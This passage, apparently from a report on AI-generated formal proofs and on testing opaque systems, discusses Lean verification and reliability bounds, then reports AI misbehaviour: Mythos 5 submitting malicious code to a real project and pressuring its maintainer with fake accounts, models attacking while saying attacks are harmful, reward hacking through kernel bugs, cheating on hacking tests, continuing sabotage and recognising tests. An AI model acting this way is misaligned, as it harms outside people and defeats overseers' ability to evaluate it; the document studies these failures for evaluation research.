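Compiling means having Lean process all the files and report any errors. This is routine for small projects, but Xena's blogger had trouble compiling an earlier one, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic had generated. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because code from an AI system could in theory delete his files. Then his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

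Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published his results as they came in, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release. Within a day, dozens of other people had compiled the code and produced the same raw proof file. The later checks used this file, which contains only the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

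### Matching the proof to the statement

A theorem named "riemannHypothesis" may not state the Riemann hypothesis. An author or an AI system could define something trivial under a familiar name, or alter a copy of Mathlib so that "riemannZeta" means another function. A reader who read only the last of 17 million lines might not notice.

To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that the statement matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. One of them, Lean's *Comparator*, comes with a list of assumptions, such as that the sandbox works and that the kernel is correct, or at least one of two kernels if the user runs both. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

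### Checking the proof itself

Lean's official kernel checked every file on the day of the release and rejected none. Since a mistake in that kernel might let a false proof through, people also ran independently written kernels. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes. Another kernel, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

Con-leche comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). So if set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and its proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked the proof. Despite the apparent circularity, this check could mislead someone only if the official kernel had a bug and the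 proof about con-leche ran into it.

Con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that turns it into a running program has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method.

Interpreting the results also took some knowledge. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because they did not support one construction in it. A newer con-leche handled the construction, but a tester who did not know what the exit code meant could have mistaken the earlier result for a rejection. The joint statement also slightly overstated the evidence. It lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the raw proof file, but Maier reports that this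 run was still going on 22 November, a day after the statement. This hardly weakens the result, because the official kernel had already accepted the same proof file by file.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five statements in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels in his test accepted it the next day, after five hours.

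### Proofs of the wrong statement

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and famous, and experts have examined it for a long time. Most formal statements are longer, less well known, and less thoroughly examined.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in two lines of Lean that looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

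Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this mistake, because no valid proof exists. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author tries to exclude zero but accidentally requires *a* to be both greater than zero and equal to zero. No number meets this condition, so the theorem covers no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

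The Lean code may also prove a true and interesting result other than the one the paper promises. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), OpenAI says in its notes that roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI released the code alongside the papers and did not claim that it covered more.

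Even an accurate and complete formal statement can be too long for anyone to have read. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification, but Mathlib lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups, so the statement relies on an AI-generated library. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines of that library, and the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

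He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the library defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. This reasoning is good but incomplete. A definition that covered other groups as well as the real one would leave the theorem true but weaker than mathematicians think.

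### A disproof that was wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Collatz conjectured that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 eventually leads to 1 from any positive whole number. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence continues 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception, including Kumar, whose proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

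*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Lean users can define new types of object, and the kernel is supposed to check every part of a definition. In one unusual arrangement, a part dropped out before the kernel had checked it, so a user could put nonsense in that part and use it to prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction. If p and not-p are both theorems, then "p or the Collatz conjecture is false" is a theorem because p is. But not-p rules out p, so the conjecture must be false, and the same steps would also prove that it is true.

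The false proof also passed nanoda, the independent kernel. The two kernels had different bugs, unlike the anti-missile programs that students and coding agents wrote, which had shared faults. Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel had missed, but it had a separate bug. Its developers had already fixed that bug, and the proof passed only a week-old version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, did share the official kernel's bug, because its author had copied the relevant part of the design.

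Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that independent checkers were worthwhile, because he knew of none that had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura described several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialising in security to look for more errors in the official kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught every one he found. This only partly addresses Paulson's doubt, because Selsam was deliberately looking for errors.

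The developers released a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report, but the case shows a risk in training models to produce Lean proofs. If a model is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof, it could reward-hack by exploiting a bug in the kernel. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who worries about this because reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors".

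### When the prose and the code differ

Many AI-generated results consist of a paper for people to read and Lean code for a computer to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the code may not confirm the paper.

ChatGPT was asked to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. ChatGPT produced a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong.

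Requiring a system to revise its code until Lean accepts it encourages the system to repair a bad argument, and Lean does not check whether the result resembles the original.

The same thing happened in important work. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time, and released a paper with Lean code. One step in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. The two arguments use sums whose terms shrink at different rates, one as the inverse cube of the frequency and the other as the inverse fourth power. Another bound differs between the paper and the code in both content and proof.

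Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem. They object that it provides no guarantee for the argument in the paper, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong. This makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in her own work can't rely on the Lean code, because the code doesn't prove that bound.

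They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate all texts faithfully. People can still check a particular paper. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool for this that shows each condition of a Lean theorem next to the matching assumption in the paper, so an author can confirm the conditions one at a time without reading the Lean proofs. In one of the developers' own papers, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that nobody could repair.

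### Proving that software is correct

People can use the same method on programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) defines formal verification as mathematically proving that software meets a precise specification. A successful proof therefore verifies the system for every input that the specification covers. The proof is often three to ten times as long as the program, and large projects have taken experts years, so people have mostly used formal verification for critical software such as compilers and encryption.

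AI systems could make the proofs much less work to produce, but people still have to say what they want proved. De Moura describes an AI system that translated zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and proved that compressing a file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original file, at every compression level.

That guarantee is valuable because a faulty compression program can damage files. But the theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. The translated program also passed a test suite, which can cover some of what the theorem leaves out.

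*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in the design of protocols that keep records on several computers consistent. An AI agent proposes a protocol, writes a formal model of it in Lean, and proves that the model has certain safety properties, which experts choose in advance. A protocol that never answered any request would never give inconsistent answers, so the experts also have to think about what they want besides consistency. And because the proof is about the model, somebody has to make sure that the model matches the software that will run.

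Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of a theorem such as Riemann's for more than a century, but software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what it should do. The person who ordered a program may not know what she wanted until she sees it do something else.

### Whether the checks establish truth

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on the formal verification of software. They argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem by reading it, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it. They said nobody would do any of this with a long, dull proof that a program works, so such proofs could never inspire the same confidence.

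Two of them, DeMillo and Lipton, returned to the subject after OpenAI's release. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) makes some claims about whether machine-checked proofs establish truth and others about whether an unread proof is worth having. A reader could accept either kind of claim and reject the other.

DeMillo and Lipton's argument about definitions starts with Leonhard Euler, who proved in the 1750s that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had not thought of these solids, and mathematicians needed about a century to work out which ones the formula applies to. DeMillo and Lipton think formal definitions hide the same kind of problem.

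DeMillo and Lipton are right that a kernel can't tell whether a definition is the one people need, as the unread definitions of the sporadic groups illustrate. But Euler's case is an odd objection to Lean. If he had written a definition of a polyhedron that allowed picture frames, his formula would have been false and no valid proof would have compiled, so he would have had to confront the exceptions much sooner. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that, for really interesting theorems, arguments over definitions will never end and formal provers will always report failure. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis have already refuted this prediction.

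They then ask how the checker itself is checked. They write that accepting a Lean proof requires trusting the AI model that found it, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can add hidden behaviour to a program whose source code looks harmless.

Trust in the AI model does not belong on this list, because the kernel checks a proof the same way whatever its source. The remaining items do, and the Collatz case shows that the worry is practical. DeMillo and Lipton blame that case on blind spots shared by the official kernel and nanoda, but the postmortem found two unrelated bugs. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass kernels written by different authors in different languages, one of which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction.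 That falls short of certainty, and the promise of "absolute correctness" that DeMillo and Lipton quote from Lean's website goes too far, but it is far better checking than most theorems get. OpenAI retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

DeMillo and Lipton's best point about truth is that a flaw in a shared library could spread. If thousands of theorems depend on a lemma that was wrongly accepted because of a bug, all of them are in doubt. But people can repair this kind of damage quickly, because Con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, while nobody can reread every published paper that relied on a faulty one.

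*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that the three critics were right in their 1979 paper that accepting a theorem is a social process, but wrong about where that process would end up. This fits the Riemann case well. Dozens of people scrutinised Alpöge's result by examining its statement, its axioms and the programs that checked it, and they left the kernels to check the argument.

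### Whether a proof has to be understood

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, has a different objection. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes claims Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

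For someone who has only read the joint statement, he is plainly right. But the authority is unusually easy to challenge, because anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the Riemann proof and run con-leche on it, without credentials or permission. They would still have to trust software they have probably not read, but that is less trust than mathematicians place in each other whenever they cite a theorem from a field they don't know.

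In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede admit that mathematicians depend on each other in this way. They value proof because anyone could in principle check it without taking another person's word. In their view, a proof must therefore be intelligible, and mathematicians must be able to share its ideas.

In an earlier account of how opaque networks can help science, Duede required only that the justification not depend on the network. The Riemann proof meets that condition, since the kernels' result doesn't depend on anything about Claude. But the proof lacks a justification that a person can follow. People may reasonably reserve the word "proof" for arguments they can understand, but this would not make the Riemann hypothesis any less likely to be true.

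DeMillo and Lipton are too harsh about the value of an unread proof. They say it transmits one bit, verified or not verified, and they consider its usefulness effectively zero if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, whose answers were certain only if the Riemann hypothesis also held for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's release proves that it does, so the test is now certain, and a programmer can use it without understanding any of the proof. The proof also removes that condition from the many other published results that assume the hypothesis.

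Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable example for unread proofs, since the question was 167 years old and mathematicians knew exactly why they wanted the answer. But somebody has to think of the next question and the definitions it needs. Checking also depends on understanding, because if number theorists no longer understood the zeta function, nobody could have confirmed that the formal statement was the right one.

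DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company that says it has solved an important problem should send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society who can explain the result and answer questions. Nobody could have done this for the Riemann hypothesis when the kernels accepted the proof. Alpöge plans to give talks, and he expects people to simplify the argument greatly. Sernau's version was already more than 200 times shorter than the original, and the kernels can check any shorter version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has used several AI models to write a 265-page guide for human readers. The draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in the language of classical number theory, but does not yet fully prove any of them.

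## What testing shows about a system whose workings are unknown

A formal proof can cover every input, but only if somebody can state precisely what the system should do. Nobody can do this for a cancer detector, or for a language model that works on a company's software. Testers usually run such a system on many cases and count the mistakes. They can do this without knowing how the system works, and medicine has long relied on similar evidence.

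### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for more than half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued from such cases that doctors can reasonably rely on AI systems that nobody can explain.

An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand because she knows nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors know far fewer of the causes of disease, so their explanations are often wrong. London therefore considers a careful trial better evidence than a plausible theory. He concludes that hospitals should judge a system by how accurately it performs a particular task compared with the alternatives. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something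 that makes up for the extra errors.

London describes several cases in which doctors trusted an explanation and patients suffered. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. But when researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, more of them developed cancer and died, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

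He wants developers to test a system on data from several places and compare it with ordinary care in trials that follow patients forward in time. He then wants hospitals to use it only for tasks on which it has passed such tests, and to keep checking it. The REDMOD study shows how accurate the model's flags were, but not whether flagged patients live longer.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect. Every aspirin tablet contains the same substance, and patients' bodies are broadly similar. A neural network can respond very differently to two inputs that look alike to a person, so a few thousand test cases may reveal less of its possible behaviour than a trial with a few thousand patients reveals of a drug's effects. It also matters whether anyone reviews the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate,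 finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

### Computational reliabilism

Humphreys' account of opacity seems to lead to a sceptical conclusion. If nobody can follow all the steps of a large computation, perhaps nobody is justified in believing its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reject this conclusion and call their own view *computational reliabilism*. They wrote about computer simulations, and their argument has four steps:

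1. Nobody can follow and check every step of a large computation.
2. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
3. People can have good reasons to think a computation reliable without following its steps.
4. So people can be justified in believing the result of a computation that they can't follow.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, but a bad machine may produce one good cup by luck. In Goldman's version, the drinker doesn't have to know that the machine is reliable. But Durán and Formanek ask scientists to give reasons for trusting their methods, because scientists spend much of their time giving such reasons.

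Most of the argument depends on the third premise. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Scientists build several different models and see whether they give the same result.
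- *A history of successes and failures* with the same techniques.
- *Expert knowledge*, both of the subject and of how to program the simulation.

One example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the population into a grid of cells linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second predicted that 5–10% more of the population would be infected. This agreement is useful evidence, but both simulations started from the same initial conditions. If those were wrong, both could have been wrong about the peak, just as independently written programs can share a mistake.

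Durán and Formanek admit that each source of evidence needs its own justification and that they can't say where this chain of justifications ends. The same is true of a thermometer, so this is hardly an objection to computers in particular. Durán and Formanek also have no way to measure how much each source contributes, which is a bigger problem for a tester who has to decide whether the evidence is enough.

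The argument is weaker for machine learning than for simulations. Verification compares a program with equations, and a trained network has none for its task. Engineers can verify the code that trained the network, but they cannot verify that the network correctly carries out a method nobody has written down. Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge alone as a rather weak source, so the argument depends mostly on validation, which for a trained network means testing its outputs.

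In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to machine learning and warns against treating accuracy as sufficient. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted or were wanted by police from people with no convictions. Given one photograph from each group, it correctly identified which was which about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. The original network had therefore probably found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, which Wu and Zhang presented as a law about the faces of non-criminals.

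Durán still considers the classifier unreliable. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the positions of planets well, although it was wrong about how they move. The labels in the face study recorded what police and courts had done, which depends on more than whether someone has committed a crime. And the network may have relied on differences between the sources of the photographs, much as a retinal model could rely on differences between cameras. More test photographs of the same kind would not expose either problem, so someone has to know where the photographs and labels came from.

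Suppose a face-recognition system almost always identifies the right suspect, but once picks out an innocent person. Humphreys raised a different objection based on such cases, arguing that a single error may be serious enough for us to stop calling the system reliable, even though it barely changes the statistics. A reliabilist can fairly answer that reliability never meant infallibility, but a tester who counts all errors equally will miss what worries Humphreys. She should set a separate, much lower limit for serious errors and work out how many tests it would take to show that the system meets it.

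### What a clean record supports

Suppose she runs the system on n independent cases and it never fails. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If each case fails with probability p, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. She can look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

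n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation then becomes

p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The system may be much better than the bound, or even perfect, but the tests alone can't show that.

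| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one hour per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 340,000 years |

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 1 in 630. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the tester would need a total of about 4,750 tests with no second failure.

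The programs that coding agents wrote for the anti-missile exercise show that passing a small number of tests can be weak evidence of reliability. Passing all 200 acceptance tests supports only the claim that a program fails less than 1.5% of the time. The worst accepted program failed about 1.05% of the time. A program with that failure rate has roughly a 12% chance of passing 200 tests, so it isn't surprising that one was accepted.

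The calculation also assumes that nobody changes the system during testing. If developers fix a failure and rerun the same 3,000 tests, a clean result is weak evidence about new cases, because they have fitted the system to those tests.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Designers of aircraft controls and similar systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability of between one in ten million and one in a billion during a mission of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to confirm this by testing. In its strictest case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours, a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testers would wait over a million years to see that failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if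 they ran 10,000 at once.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program improves as people remove its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. Assuming this trend continued, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug would show up about once in 100 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

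Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, a test that would take a million years for a flight controller takes about 16 months. A flight controller must process ten or more inputs a second in flight, so running each input in a tenth of a second saves no time.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year by asking what a tester should expect next. Suppose she starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure. Her chance of seeing another s hours without one is then

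t / (t + s)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, a tester can expect a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. To be confident of the billion hours, she would need strong reasons for confidence before testing began. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

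Few uses of language models need a failure rate as low as an aircraft's, but a popular model is used so often that even rare failures add up. If people gave a model 100 million tasks a day (an invented figure) and it failed on 1 in 1,000, it would fail 100,000 times a day. Developers can run millions of short tests on many computers at once, so computing time is less of an obstacle than it was for Butler and Finelli, but someone still has to judge the results.

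### Failures that the tester misses

Butler and Finelli noticed that deciding whether an output is right can take much longer than producing it. The 3/n bound also assumes that every decision is correct. If a grader catches only a fraction d of the failures, a clean record limits the failures she would catch, which occur at a rate of d × p. The bound on the true rate becomes

p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

If a grader catches half of all failures, 3,000 tests in which she finds none can show only that the failure rate is likely below 1 in 500. If she never notices a certain kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often it occurs, however many are run. A tester can estimate the share of failures a grader catches by mixing in outputs known to be wrong and counting how many she catches, provided they resemble the system's real mistakes.

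A model can also pass a test without doing the task. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of posts by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the institute's researchers found cheating in all of their tests of models' hacking abilities. A grader who looked only at the final answer could count a cheat as a success.

### Tests that do not resemble use

A test record with no errors supports the 3/n bound only for cases like those tested. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and the cases it handles in use. The model that predicted sex from retinal photographs was about eight percentage points less accurate at a hospital whose patients had more eye disease.

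Distribution shift is especially harmful after *shortcut learning*, in which a model learns to rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. In a well-known case that London discusses, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction was correct for the hospitals in the data because they usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the care saved them. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have removed the care that made the prediction true.

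London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal treatment, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. He is right, and this is why he wants each use tested separately. But the network's predictions would also have matched another 10,000 records from the same hospitals, and a trial of the new use might have revealed the problem through the deaths of asthma patients.

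Testers of language models face a similar problem. The easiest way to test a model is to ask it short questions and grade the answers, but people increasingly give models tasks that take hours. In July 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers deliberately allowed access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures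 in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary to avoid running out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

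With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A tester who had only asked questions could have collected thousands of good answers and put a very low upper bound on the rate of bad ones, yet learned almost nothing about what the model does in the middle of a long task. Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in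 just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the models' training to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this without knowing how the developers had trained the models.

### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike an aspirin tablet, some machines work differently when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Someone had programmed the cars to do this, but a language model may behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented companies or suspiciously convenient files.

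Models can be good at finding such clues. In April 2026 the UK institute ran an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, after taking some precautions to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A clean test result is harder to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. In November 2025, UK AISI reported that three Claude models had not sabotaged safety research in any of its tests. It warned that those tests might not detect a sophisticated model that would sabotage research only when confident of success. Of these models, the institute found that Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. So the fact that a model doesn't mention a test is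 poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

By April 2026, UK AISI had run tests that began with sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution about these results, partly because models were becoming more aware of being tested.

For the October 2026 report, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and what its written reasoning gave as the main reason when it didn't:

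| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | outside the exercise or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | outside the exercise or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | outside the exercise or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | outside the exercise or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | outside the exercise or harmful |
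| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised much more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. In only 2% of its runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was being tested, though when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

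Recognising a simulation can also bias the results in the other direction, because a model might attack more readily if nobody real can be hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Its 32% may therefore overstate how readily it would attack on the real internet. The July incident is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation, since Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while attacking them.

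Mythos 5 often concluded on bad evidence that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, but human programmers also write such files to give Claude instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

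More tests of the same kind would not show how a model behaves when it is less likely to recognise a test. Suppose Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 independent runs (an invented number). The rule of three would put its failure rate below 1%, but only in situations that the model recognises as tests about as often as it did in those runs. Testers can make their tests more realistic or examine records of real use, where a failure may already have hurt someone. More effort is not guaranteed to find every fault, because cryptographic theory shows that someone could plant certain faults in a model so that no practical amount of testing would reveal them.

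### What a mechanism would add

A system's successes in a test are evidence of how it will perform in similar cases. To draw conclusions about different cases, a tester needs some reason to think that whatever produced the successes will still be present. Knowing the mechanism can provide that reason. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane found that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain but also protect the stomach lining. His discovery explained why aspirin relieves pain and can cause ulcers, and it gave doctors reason to expect ulcers from other drugs that work the same way.

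Partial knowledge of a system can be enough to predict a failure. A doctor who learned only that the pneumonia network gave patients lower risk scores if they had asthma could have predicted that it would fail if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home. She could have done so without understanding the rest of the network and before any patient died. Caruana and colleagues preferred less accurate models because people could see the weight those models gave to asthma and correct it.

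London's warning applies here too, since radical mastectomy was also based on a proposed mechanism, which was false. An untested mechanism is a poor substitute for a track record and is more useful for deciding which tests to run next.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% in the hacking exercises, so a tester who looked only at their actions would expect the same from both. But GPT-5.5's written reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while Opus 5.5's mostly referred to harm or the limits of the exercise. If those were the real reasons, removing the obstacles should make GPT-5.5 attack more often but not Opus 5.5, which testers can check by rerunning the exercises without them. The written reasoning may not reflect what caused the behaviour, though, which is one reason to examine a model's internals as well.

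## What looking inside a model adds to testing it

The strong form of the argument for examining a system's internals is that testers can find or rule out some faults only if they know how the system reaches its outputs. The usual example is the pneumonia network that predicted a lower risk of death for asthma patients, although that case supports a weaker claim than people often take from it.

### The asthma rule

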